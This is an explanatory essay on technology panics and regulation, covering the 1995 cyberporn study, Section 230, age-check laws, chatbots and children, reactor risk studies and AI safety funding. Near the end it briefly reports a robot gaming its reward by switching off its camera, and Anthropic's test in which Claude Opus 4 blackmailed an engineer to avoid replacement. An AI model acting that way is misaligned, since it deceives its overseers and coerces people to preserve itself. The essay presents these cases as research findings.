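In the summer of 1995 the *Georgetown Law Journal* published a study of online pornography by Marty Rimm, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University. The journal did not use peer review. Rimm had agreed with the journal and *Time* magazine that nobody else could read the study before publication, according to 21stC's *Cyberporn study*. *Time* put a pale, open-mouthed child at a keyboard on its cover. On 26 June, the day the issue appeared, Senator Charles Grassley told the Senate in his speech *Cyberporn* (Grassley, 1995) that the university had surveyed 900,000 images, "all on the Internet", and that 83.5 percent were pornographic.

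Grassley had combined findings from two different sources. The 900,000 items included stories and descriptions as well as pictures, and Rimm had collected them from adult bulletin boards, private services that customers dialled directly. These services were not part of the internet, and they asked for proof of age. The 83.5 percent figure referred only to the groups where people stored pictures on Usenet, a system of public message boards on the internet. Mike Godwin, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, compared Rimm's method to judging all printed matter by the adult bookshops of Times Square.

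Other numbers in the study were much less alarming. Rosenberg (1995), in *Talking Back to Time*, pointed out that *Time* had printed two of them without multiplying them:

pornographic images as a share of Usenet messages (3%) × Usenet's share of internet traffic (11.5%) = about 0.35% of internet traffic

Rimm objected that picture files are much larger than text messages, and put the share at 2.5 percent. Rosenberg found this persuasive, but 2.5 percent is still far below 83.5 percent. Rimm had also examined 11,576 sites on the World Wide Web, the easiest part of the internet for a child to use, and found sexual images on nine of them.

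Within days, scholars and journalists criticized the study in detail on the Well, an online discussion service that *Time*'s reporter, Philip Elmer-DeWitt, used regularly. *Time* acknowledged serious criticisms in a follow-up on 24 July, as CMC Magazine (1995) noted, and Grassley dropped Rimm from the witness list for a Senate hearing. EFF's *TIME Magazine's Moral Mazes* adds that Donna Hoffman, a Vanderbilt professor, had warned Elmer-DeWitt about the study's method while he was still writing. Twenty years later, in *Finding Marty Rimm*, Elmer-DeWitt (2015) called his article by far the worst story of his career and wrote that he had sensed the problem but was too scared of losing the cover.

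Rimm's flawed study probably didn't produce the Communications Decency Act. Senator James Exon had introduced the bill in February 1995, and the Senate passed it by 84 votes to 16 on 14 June, twelve days before Grassley's speech. Elmer-DeWitt wrote in 2015 that Exon had looked through a folder of Rimm's findings, but Elmer-DeWitt's 1995 article describes a different folder, full of pictures that a friend of Exon's had downloaded. Exon invited senators to look at the pictures, and few then wanted to cast a televised vote that an opponent could call pro-pornography. The public was more divided. In a *Time*/CNN poll that month, 42 percent wanted broadcast-style control of sexual content online and 48 percent did not.

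Congress also kept Exon's rules after critics had discredited Rimm, so the study probably spread alarm more than it changed votes. Its faults did not mean that parents had nothing to worry about. Scott Finer, a communications consultant, told The Spokesman-Review that the internet was far more than porn, "but porn is there".

### Opposite remedies in one law

Exon wanted to punish anyone who exposed a child to indecent material. Representatives Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, were reacting to a libel case and wanted to help companies and parents block such material.

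Under American law, a newspaper was liable for any libel it printed, while a bookshop was liable only if it knew or should have known about the libel. Kosseff (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, explains how judges applied this distinction online. One judge compared the online service CompuServe, which screened very little, to a bookshop. The brokerage Stratton Oakmont later sued Prodigy, another online service, because a user had accused the firm of fraud. (Two of the firm's leaders later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.) In May 1995 a different judge classed Prodigy as a publisher because it hired moderators and used software to keep its boards fit for families. Under these rulings, a company could reduce its legal risk by not screening what users posted.

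Cox and Wyden's bill barred courts from treating a company as the publisher of what its users wrote, and nobody could sue a company for removing objectionable material in good faith. Another clause barred the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, from regulating the internet. Cox told the House that he did not want a "Federal Computer Commission with an army of bureaucrats". Kosseff (2023) found in *What Was the Purpose of Section 230?* that Congress never held a hearing on the bill and that the debate fills less than four pages of the official record. The House voted for the bill 420 to 4.

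Cox and Wyden had meant their bill to replace Exon's, but negotiators for the two chambers put both into the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which was mostly about telephone and television companies. They also edited Cox and Wyden's text, with almost no explanation. They deleted the ban on FCC regulation and blocked lawsuits under conflicting state laws. They changed "an information content provider" to "another information content provider", which confined the protection to material that somebody else had created. In their report, which Goldman reprints in *47 USC 230's Legislative History*, they listed overruling the Prodigy decision as one purpose.

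President Clinton signed the law on 8 February 1996, and civil liberties groups sued the same day. John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of EFF, responded by publishing a declaration that governments had no sovereignty in cyberspace.

### The Supreme Court removes Exon's half

Exon's provisions created two crimes, each carrying up to two years in prison:

- knowingly sending an obscene or indecent message to someone under 18
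- knowingly displaying "patently offensive" sexual material online where someone under 18 could see it

People who post on a public website cannot tell who will read it, so the rule on displaying material could cover almost anything sexual on the open web. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997) gives examples from the trial, including Edward Weston's nude photographs on a museum's site and safer-sex advice written in street language for teenagers. Publishers had a defence if they checked ages by credit card or adult password. But the trial court found that nobody could reliably check ages in chat rooms, newsgroups or email, and that the cost of card checks would force many non-commercial websites to close.

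Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for seven of the nine justices, accepted that the government could protect children. But he ruled that it could not suppress so much speech between adults when less restrictive methods might work as well. The trial court had expected one such method, software that lets parents block material, to "soon be widely available". The software did arrive, as the court forecast, but many parents don't use it, and it helps little when a child borrows a friend's phone.

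The Court left in place the ban on obscene material, which the First Amendment does not protect. Nobody had challenged Cox and Wyden's provision, now known as Section 230, so it also survived.

### Why the surviving half mattered more

In April 1995, days after a bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, somebody posted notices on America Online advertising T-shirts that joked about the attack. The notices gave the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with them, and angry callers threatened him. Zeran complained to the company, but more notices appeared. In November 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected America Online even though it knew about the notices. Kosseff points out that judges could have read the law more narrowly and held a company liable once it knew about the material, as a bookshop would be. Other courts quickly adopted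 the broad reading.

Suppose a website carries ten million posts a day, and one in a million leads to a lawsuit that the owner would win after spending $30,000 on lawyers. The owner would face ten lawsuits a day and spend about $110 million a year on them. A start-up facing such costs would delete whatever anyone complained about, or stop accepting posts. Legal immunity removes most of the cost if it lets judges dismiss these cases immediately.

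Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, later told the Senate Commerce Committee that it was the foundation of Facebook, Wikipedia, Yelp and many other sites. He is hardly neutral, and experience with copyright, which Section 230 does not cover, suggests that websites could have managed with less protection. Under a 1998 law, websites that host users' material have to remove infringing copies when the owner complains, or risk losing their protection from copyright liability. YouTube became enormous under that rule, although it removes some lawful videos because of mistaken or dishonest complaints.

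Exon's provisions had made the magazine covers, but judges blocked them within months, so they had little direct effect on the industry. The *Reno* decision mattered more because it gave online speech full constitutional protection. Section 230 turned out to matter most, but it got only a few articles, and hardly anyone outside a small circle was following it. The most important decision in American policy on modified crops drew similarly little attention.

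### The villain changes

The hopeful story dominated American politics for about fifteen years. As late as 2011, many journalists credited Facebook and Twitter with helping Egyptians bring down their president. Then Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how much data the American government collected from internet companies. In 2018 reporters showed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained personal information from tens of millions of Facebook users. In 2021 a former Facebook employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal research in which some teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies. Researchers still dispute how much harm screen time does.

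People now worry about surveillance, addiction and the power of a few companies. In *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI*, Marwick (2026) argues that curbing this power was "high on voters' minds" in the November 2026 midterm elections. Several winning candidates did campaign against large technology companies, but voters were also angry about prices, tariffs and a war.

In the 1995 narrative, the villain was a stranger who posted pictures, and a company like Prodigy was the parents' ally. By 2021 critics were accusing the companies, which makes this an accountability argument. The change also gave lawyers a way around Section 230, which protects companies from liability for what their users post. Families and state governments began suing over features that the companies themselves had designed, such as endless feeds and constant notifications.

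In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability but does not protect a company from being sued. Mike Masnick of Techdirt objected that the whole point of the law was to get bad cases dismissed early. His objection has some force, since the website in the example above would spend $110 million a year on cases it won. Later that month, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled with 52 attorneys general. It admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, check users' ages, and limit teenagers' daily and night-time use (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

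### Age checks return

In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check visitors' ages, but did not overturn *Reno*. The Texas law is much narrower than Exon's because it covers only commercial sites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors.

Governments have since regulated much more than pornography. The table draws on *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026) and *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

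| Place | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | No accounts on major social media platforms under 16 | In force since December 2025 |
| European Union | No social networking or video-sharing accounts under 15 | European Commission proposed it in September 2026 |
| California | No autoplay or personalised feeds under 16 | Governor signed it in September 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Apps and devices must block nude images for children | Government announced it in September 2026 |

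Australia has the only results so far, and they are modest. According to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026), the regulator found that the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4 percent in December to 42.1 percent in March. But the share who used the platforms, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent, so many children who lost an account probably kept using the platforms without one. The long summer holiday also ended between the two measurements, which might explain part of the decline.

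Researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 adolescents and found that more than 85 percent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms three months into the country's social media ban. Some used fake accounts or borrowed a relative's. According to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), about two thirds of the adolescents had encountered an age check, but they often only had to state their age.

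iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* reports that the Australian government compares the ban to minimum drinking ages. Many teenagers break those too, but few people want to abolish them. The comparison is partly fair, since a law can help parents to refuse even if it is poorly enforced. But platforms keep records of what their users say, which bars don't usually do. Platforms also have to check adults to find the children, and some adults have good reasons to stay anonymous. Opponents of Exon's law raised this problem too, and better technology has not removed it.

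### Children and chatbots

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, which denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. In September 2026 California adopted a statute known as Adam's Law. Lau and colleagues report that it requires companies offering companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, to have crisis procedures, parental controls and outside audits of child safety.

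Schools have also restricted AI. Education Week (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, reported that New York City had banned generative AI for pupils in elementary and middle schools, and that Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all students. These rules cover only part of a child's day. Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reports that researchers found no significant change in children's use of chatbots after the ban. There is therefore no sign yet that children have replaced social media with AI.

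Parents in 1995 feared the strangers their children might meet online. A companion chatbot involves no other person, but it will answer a lonely child at any hour, for as long as the child keeps typing. Filtering is also harder, because the same program may help with algebra and then discuss suicide. But a company can change how its chatbot responds to every child at once, and no company had that control over the strangers on Usenet.

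Both stories from the 1990s are back in Congress. *Congress's AI bill pile-up* (Constantin, 2026) describes a week in July when members introduced bills to fight childhood cancer with AI and others to restrict chatbots. A month earlier, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026), the White House had proposed that Congress block state AI laws and, in return, pass federal rules on child safety and age checks. Free speech groups objected.

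The offer resembles the 1996 law, which also combined protection for children with protection for an industry. Blocking state laws differs from granting immunity because federal rules could replace them, but the history of Section 230 is a reason to read that part of the bill first. The child-safety rules will get most of the attention, but they may not pass. The Senate approved the Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3 in 2024, and two years later the White House was still bargaining over it.

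### Who answers for a chatbot's words

Negotiators put the word "another" into Section 230 without explanation, and it may now determine whether the law protects AI companies from liability for what their chatbots write. Facebook is protected when a user posts a lie because another person created it, but a company whose chatbot composes a lie may itself be the creator. Cox and Wyden have both said they do not think their law covers generative AI, though the Supreme Court has not decided the question.

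A court in Munich has reached a similar view under German law. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two publishers to scams. According to Techdirt, the court ordered Google to stop spreading the claims because it considered the summaries Google's own content rather than a list of other people's pages.

That reasoning works well for a false statement that appears in none of the sources. It is harder to apply when a chatbot accurately summarises a false newspaper article, or when a user asks it to write something defamatory and then publishes the result, because somebody other than the company also contributed. Some legislators want to settle such cases in favour of the people harmed. In October 2026 a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

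### Must lawmakers avoid repeating social media?

Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a May 2023 hearing on AI, at which OpenAI's Sam Altman testified, by saying that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media." He wanted Congress to act on AI before the dangers became real. Politicians often connect social media and AI. Senator Rick Scott, quoted by the Maryland radio station WFMD, describes constituents as "scared to death" of both.

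The argument goes like this:

1. Social media did serious harm.
2. Earlier laws would have prevented much of it.
3. AI will also become harder to regulate as companies grow and people come to depend on it.
4. So legislators should act now.

Researchers dispute how far premise 1 is true, at least for the average child. The problem with premise 2 is that Congress did legislate early, passing Section 230 eight years before Facebook opened. Many of the people who complain about delay also blame Section 230 for the harm. Their account suggests that Congress made a bad choice in 1996 and then failed to correct it, which is as much an argument for caution about granting immunity as for speed. Defenders of Section 230 think that Congress was right to hold back, and that earlier restrictions would have prevented Wikipedia along with the worst of Facebook.

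The Australian results don't settle the matter. Supporters of early action can argue that the ban came after children had formed their habits, and sceptics can argue that such bans don't work however early they start. Better evidence would come from children who reach 12 or 13 with the ban already in place.

Premise 3 is more convincing. Companies with a billion users can afford lobbyists, and parents find it harder to refuse a child something that every classmate has. But legislators are already moving faster on AI. Australia's ban came 21 years after Facebook launched, whereas California passed its first law on companion chatbots in 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared.

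Acting early also means writing rules for products that will soon change. One answer is a law that expires unless legislators renew it. Congress has narrowed Section 230 significantly only once, in 2018, to allow more lawsuits over sex trafficking. If Section 230 had been set to expire every ten years, Congress would have had to hold hearings and vote on renewing it in 2006, the year Google bought YouTube, and again in 2016. Internet companies would have lobbied hard for renewal each time and might well have won.

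## How public fears and hopes decide what gets researched

Legislators deciding whether to keep children off social media want to know how much harm it does, but researchers still disagree. Earlier legislators asked much the same question about comics and television. Each time, public worry determined what psychologists studied, and by the time the psychologists had useful answers, the public was usually worried about something newer.

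### From radio addicts to screen time

Americans owned about 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941 Mary Preston, a paediatrician, published a study of several hundred children aged 6 to 16. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime and horror on the radio and at the cinema, and compared them to chronic alcoholics. The heaviest users were more nervous and had more trouble eating and sleeping, but this does not show that the programmes and films were the cause. Nervous children may seek out frightening stories, and an unhappy home could cause both the symptoms and the habit.

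Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, begins with Preston's study because it looks so much like recent work on smartphones. A technology panic is a period of intense public worry about a technology, and the term does not settle whether the worry is justified. In Greek myth Sisyphus has to push a boulder up a hill for ever, because it always rolls back down. Orben thinks psychologists are in a similar position, and describes four stages:

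1. *Worry forms.* Young people take up a technology quickly. Adults assume that it affects all of them in the same way, and connect it with a problem they already have, such as youth crime.
2. *Politicians hand the worry to scientists.* Standing up for children wins headlines, and paying for research is easier than dealing with poverty or bad schools.
3. *Researchers begin again.* They have no shared theory that would let them apply what others learned about the previous technology.
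4. *The next technology arrives before the answers do.* Public attention and research money move to it.

In the third stage of the cycle, researchers usually start by asking whether a medium harms children in general. Later they ask which children are harmed and by which programmes, and eventually how a child's mood affects what the child chooses. By 1941 Herta Herzog was already studying how the effects of radio depended on age. Television researchers still went back to the general question, as did researchers who later compared teenagers' total screen time with their rates of depression.

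Evidence often did little to calm people once a panic had started. A large British study found that television did not make children more aggressive, but an American task force later named violent programmes as a major contributor to violence in the country. Weak evidence could also have a large effect. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comics for delinquency, and his book helped bring about restrictions on them. The comics historian Carol Tilley showed in 2012 that Wertham had altered and exaggerated his case notes.

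Slow research matters because, as David Collingridge pointed out in 1980, a government can change a technology easily only while it is new, when nobody yet knows what harm it will do.

### When the worry is justified

Orben's examples are nearly all things that children do for fun, and several are famous because the worry now looks silly. By contrast, the people who worried about leaded petrol in 1924 turned out to be right. Workers who made the additive died that year, and newspapers called it "loony gas". A government committee studied it for only a few months, found no good grounds for a ban, and asked for more research. Industry paid for most of that research over the next forty years.

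Social media may also be a justified worry. In 2022 a London coroner found that "the negative effects of online content" had contributed to the suicide of Molly Russell, who was 14. Orben and Matias (2025), in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, note that a psychiatrist lost sleep for weeks after reviewing what platforms had shown Molly, while scientists were still debating whether such platforms do harm. *The Case Against Social Media*, from After Babel, cites a survey in which 44 percent of American parents named social media as the worst influence on teenagers' mental health. Parents see their children every day, so their testimony is some evidence, although parents in the 1930s were just as sure that radio was harmful.

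Randomised trials ought to be better evidence, and they have mostly found small, conflicting or no effects. But in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025), Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, including Orben, question reviews that use such trials to call the concern overstated. If researchers pay one girl to leave Instagram for a month, she might escape some cruel comments but also miss a party her classmates arranged there. The trial measures what happens when one person leaves, but a legislator needs to know what would happen if the whole class left.

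Orben's first proposals, in 2020, were mainly for researchers, who should study one feature of a technology and one group of users, report how large the effect is and how long it lasts, and share their data. Orben also suggested a "science court", in which experts would recommend a policy before the evidence was complete and others would monitor the results.

The 2025 proposals with Matias go further by having governments require less evidence to start testing a remedy than to prove the harm, and test remedies while research on the harm continues. The researchers call this "minimum viable evidence". If a company obstructed outside scientists, the amount of evidence required would fall. The public would also report harms to registries, as people already do with polluted rivers. In an account published by the University of Cambridge, the researchers accuse technology companies of leaving safety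 research to outsiders, withholding the data and then using the lack of evidence to resist regulation.

Lowering the threshold for secretive companies is probably the best of these ideas, because it gives them a reason to share what they know. Registries would reveal new problems quickly but could not show how often a technology had caused them. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 90,000 of a billion chatbot users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. Even if every report in a registry were true, researchers would still need a comparison group to estimate how many deaths chatbots had caused.

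### Counting the ways a reactor can fail

Officials also paid for research on reactor accidents, hoping to calm the public, but this research had a more lasting effect. WASH-740, a 1957 report by a government laboratory, estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people. An update in the mid-1960s raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths, and the Atomic Energy Commission did not publish it.

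Neither report gave a reliable estimate of how likely such an accident was. The Commission relied on a poll of experts for WASH-740, which suggested odds of about one in a million per reactor per year, and admitted that nobody knew the exact figure. Its later attempts to calculate the odds produced very different answers. A contractor working from operating records could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of a reactor's operation. Another method gave odds so low that, even at the pessimistic end, a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had only one major accident.

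By 1972 the Commission had lost the Calvert Cliffs case, and a senator had asked for the unpublished update. Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* how the Commission's leaders hired Norman Rasmussen, an MIT engineer, for a study that its general manager hoped would "bury" WASH-740. The study began as a $200,000 job for a few staff members and grew into a project with nearly 60 experts and a budget of several million dollars. James Ramey, the most sceptical commissioner, said he would oppose the study if it showed a single death.

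Rasmussen's team combined two kinds of diagram. An *event tree* starts with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. A *fault tree* starts with the failure of one system and works backwards to the broken parts that could cause it. The team then assigned a probability to each step.

In an invented example, a reactor's cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and each of its two backup pumps fails one time in 100. If the pump failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000, and the reactor loses its cooling once in 10 million years (1,000 × 10,000). But both pumps use the same power supply, which fails one time in 1,000. This raises the chance of losing both pumps to about 1.1 in 1,000, so the reactor loses its cooling about once in 900,000 years. An analyst who forgot the power supply would underestimate the accident rate by a factor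 of eleven.

Regulators were used to thinking of a meltdown as a one-in-a-million event. The draft of Rasmussen's report, WASH-1400, put the chance at one in 17,000 per reactor per year. With a hundred reactors, that means an 11 percent chance of at least one meltdown in twenty years. The report also found that much of the risk came from small leaks, human error and single faults that disabled several systems, rather than from the spectacular failures regulators had concentrated on.

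Few people heard about that, because the argument was about the report's executive summary. The summary had grown out of a section that Ramey added, and it compared Rasmussen's very uncertain figures with well-known risks such as plane crashes. When the final version came out in October 1975, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told the press that people living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident.

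Congressman Morris Udall complained about the summary, and the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group praised the method but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and thought the margins of error were far too narrow. An industry research institute replied, in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, that the figures were most likely pessimistic. American reactors have had one meltdown in roughly 4,500 reactor-years, which does not settle the matter, because at Rasmussen's rate the chance of at least one was about 23 percent.

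On 18 January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) withdrew any endorsement of the summary of the Reactor Safety Study and called the study's overall estimate of risk unreliable, but told its staff to keep using the method where they had enough data. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, the presenter described the decision as an admission that some official reassurance had been "unfounded". Ten weeks later a small leak and a human error melted half the core at Three Mile Island. The NRC started putting the study's insights into its rules only after that accident.

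The research also had a large gap because, in the late 1960s, the Commission had shifted its safety research from the behaviour of molten fuel to tests of emergency cooling. An industry group had assured the Commission that a major meltdown "would not be permitted to occur".

### Research on escaped microbes

The biologists who worried about recombinant DNA had no operating records, and the rules that followed the Asilomar meeting made it harder to collect any. Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) at the time, wrote in a memoir that the containment scheme "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". For example, scientists needed a P4 laboratory, the most secure kind, to test whether bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse virus could infect mice, and they did not publish the reassuring results until 1979.

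By then the NIH had already relaxed its rules, according to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that added DNA could not turn it into a dangerous germ. The NIH loosened the guidelines in December 1978, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* adds that the new version suggested shifting the burden of proof to people who wanted special precautions. The NIH adopted its plan for assessing the risks in September 1979, nine months after the main decision it might have informed.

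The experts appear to have been right, so the odd order did little damage. According to Talbot, later experiments provided part of the scientific support for further changes. In a foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters estimates that the whole episode delayed research by two or three years at most.

Ordinary laboratory hazards got much less attention, although germs had been infecting laboratory workers for decades. *The Biosafety Research Road Map* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) found little evidence on how often to recertify safety cabinets, in what order to take off protective clothing, or when workers need to shower before leaving, and it describes some of the usual practice as "folklore".

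The United States still had no programme of applied biosafety research when *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* came out in 2023. The review suggests that testing ways to kill anthrax might have prevented an accident in 2014, when government scientists may have exposed dozens of colleagues to live bacteria. It cites an estimate that $10 million would be enough to start a programme. Nobody had provided the money, probably because stories about faulty lab equipment interest the public much less than stories about new forms of life.

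### Five percent for ethics

The American government was meanwhile spending over twice that sum every year on the ethics of genetics. In October 1988, James Watson, the first head of the Human Genome Project at the NIH, announced that part of the project's budget would pay for research on its effects on society. According to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022), the share began at 3 percent and soon rose to 5, which Congress made the legal minimum in 1993. Spending grew from $1.57 million in 1990 to about $22 million in 2020. The organisers of later projects, including a national nanotechnology programme, copied the idea.

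Watson was frank about one of its uses: "It kept us from being attacked" (quoted in *Grand Challenges in Global Health*).

The programme paid mainly for work on privacy, consent, genetic testing and discrimination by insurers and employers. A review in 2000 found very few legal, philosophical or economic analyses. Dolan and colleagues suspect that the institute's interest in getting genetics into clinics left less room for research with no medical use, and for criticism of the science itself.

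The programme's independence was also a problem. In 1996 Watson's successor, Francis Collins, vetoed a planned anthology on behavioural genetics, a subject with an ugly history. Lori Andrews, who chaired the programme's working group, resigned in protest. Troy Duster, the sociologist who temporarily replaced her, asked why 95 percent of the money should go to mapping genes and 5 percent to the consequences: "What about 50:50?" The rest of the group soon resigned, and the programme lost most of its direct role in making policy.

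Dolan and colleagues still credit the research with helping to produce the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which bars health insurers and employers from using genetic tests against people but does not cover life insurance. The programme funds the centre where Dolan works, and patients' groups had campaigned for such a law for more than a decade, so it is hard to tell how much the programme contributed.

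Public fear helped fund all three programmes, but the officials who controlled the money had more influence over what was studied. Findings changed policy at very different speeds. The NIH both paid for biosafety research and wrote the rules, so it could act on what it learned within months. The NRC had the same power but acted only after an accident, while the ethicists had to persuade a legislature. Reactor research escaped Orben's cycle in one respect, because engineers now use the same kind of analysis for spacecraft and chemical plants instead of starting again with each new machine.

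### Borrowing questions from nuclear history

Popular comparisons can also influence which history researchers study. Sam Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the International Atomic Energy Agency was a precedent for regulating AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that try to learn from nuclear precedents.

Hatz searched academic databases and the web for articles and reports in English, then followed up their references. The review included works that were mainly about AI's risks or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history. It left out works that did not examine a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing treaties to military AI. These rules suit a review of lessons, but they probably exclude many writers who think there are no lessons to learn.

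The 43 works fall into four problem areas:

- *Early development.* Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies got into the wartime bomb project despite its secrecy, and concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work in the belief that they can keep a long lead.
- *International security.* Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt nuclear deterrence to AI. In their scheme, a country that tried to dominate the world with AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project.
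- *International institutions.* Many writers consider an IAEA for AI, and most of them stress that inspectors would find software much harder to track than uranium. Some propose tracking advanced chips instead.
- *Domestic safety regulation.* Writers borrow from reactor licensing, for example by asking developers to show that a risk is below a set limit before they proceed.

The last group is the newest. Hatz suggests that the European Union's AI Act and the new national safety institutes created demand for it, which would make it an example of politics directing research.

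Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear weapons can be useful because of their differences, though critics say the two are too different to compare. Nuclear history supplies concepts, such as deterrence, that help people say exactly how AI competition differs from an arms race. One warning from that history is that the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, partly because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead. A similar plan for AI could fail for the same reason. Bold ideas are also easier to discuss now because serious people once proposed such a plan.

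Hatz's defence works best for concepts and warnings, which readers can check against what they know about AI. Making bold ideas respectable helps bad ideas as much as good ones. The bomb project has inspired proposals for a national race to build superhuman AI. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, adds in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that people often get the nuclear half of the comparison wrong by assuming that physics clearly separates peaceful from military uses. Governments argued for decades over where to draw that line.

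### Where AI safety research gets its questions

Researchers thought of some AI safety problems long before the public did. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities, describes a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, so it switches off its camera. Researchers took up other topics after lawsuits, news reports or a change of government, and some work depended on what a few rich donors cared about.

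| Topic | Main source of the push | Change in 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that cheat, deceive or resist control | Researchers | Britain's Alignment Project opened with £15 million in July 2025 and had £27 million by February 2026 |
| Technical safety in general | A private foundation | Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million in February 2025, for 21 research areas |
| Chatbots and mental health | Bereaved families and the press | OpenAI offered up to $2 million in research grants in December 2025 |
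| Cyberattacks and weapons | Governments | Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 |
| Bias | Campaigners, journalists and researchers | The renamed British institute said that it would not focus on bias |

The amounts cover different periods, so they are not directly comparable, but they do show that public attention does not predict funding well. Far more people have heard of Adam Raine, whose parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, than of a robot that switches off its camera, yet the grants for mental health were much smaller than those for technical safety.

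Public concern added to an existing interest in mental health. OpenAI and MIT had published research on emotional use of ChatGPT in March 2025, five months before the lawsuit. The lawsuit and the press coverage probably added urgency. In September the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to provide information about companion chatbots. In October OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Outside scientists could not have produced that estimate, which is what Orben and Matias complain about. The estimate also cannot show whether ChatGPT made those people better or worse.

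In *From social media to artificial intelligence*, Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) expect an influx of studies on AI and children, and want researchers to correct the consistent faults in earlier studies of the internet before then. California's Adam's Law will test how well researchers do this, because someone has to decide what the law's outside auditors should measure.

Politicians can also discourage research on a topic. In March 2025 the US standards agency, NIST, removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to outside research partners and added a request to reduce "ideological bias". In June the government renamed the agency's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the White House's AI plan that July called for research on how AI systems work internally and how to control them. Some of the work therefore survived under names the new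 administration preferred.

Research also influences public stories. The AI Security Institute grew out of political alarm in 2023, and by November 2026 Andy Burnham was quoting its directors' warning to support his call for human control. Frightened politicians funded the institute, but that did not guarantee that it would give them reasons to be frightened. It could have reported that the problem was solved, and WASH-1400 shows that researchers do not always find what their funders hope for.

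A more serious difficulty is that findings can lose important context on their way to the public. In May 2025 Anthropic described a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 learned from fictional emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, the model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84 percent of runs. Newspapers around the world reported the blackmail, often without explaining that the testers had deliberately left the model little choice except to blackmail him or accept being replaced. The test was useful because it showed that the behaviour was possible, but it could not show how likely it was outside the scenario, just as the experts polled for WASH-740 could only guess at the odds of a severe accident.

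## How well past controversies have predicted later ones

When nobody can measure a danger directly, people often base forecasts on what happened with earlier technologies. Some of those forecasts are now old enough to check. In the early 2000s, many scientists, officials and campaigners expected nanotechnology to repeat the European dispute over genetically modified (GM) food.

Nanotechnology means making and using materials measured in billionths of a metre. Familiar substances can behave differently at that size, which makes them useful in sunscreens, electronics and medicines but also makes their effects on the body harder to predict.

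### "The next GM"

The campaign group ETC Group, which had fought modified crops under its earlier name, RAFI, published *The Big Down* (2003) to start a wide public debate about what it called "Atomtech". The group also made forecasts with dates, which campaigners rarely do. In a press release, its programme manager Jim Thomas predicted that the technology would attract more controversy than biotechnology by 2005 and determine profits in virtually every industry by 2010, and that the people who controlled it would be the ruling force in the world economy by 2015.

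In November 2004 ETC Group said that companies were already selling food with unlabelled nano-scale additives, and that this might start a "more intense debate" over "atomically-modified" foods.

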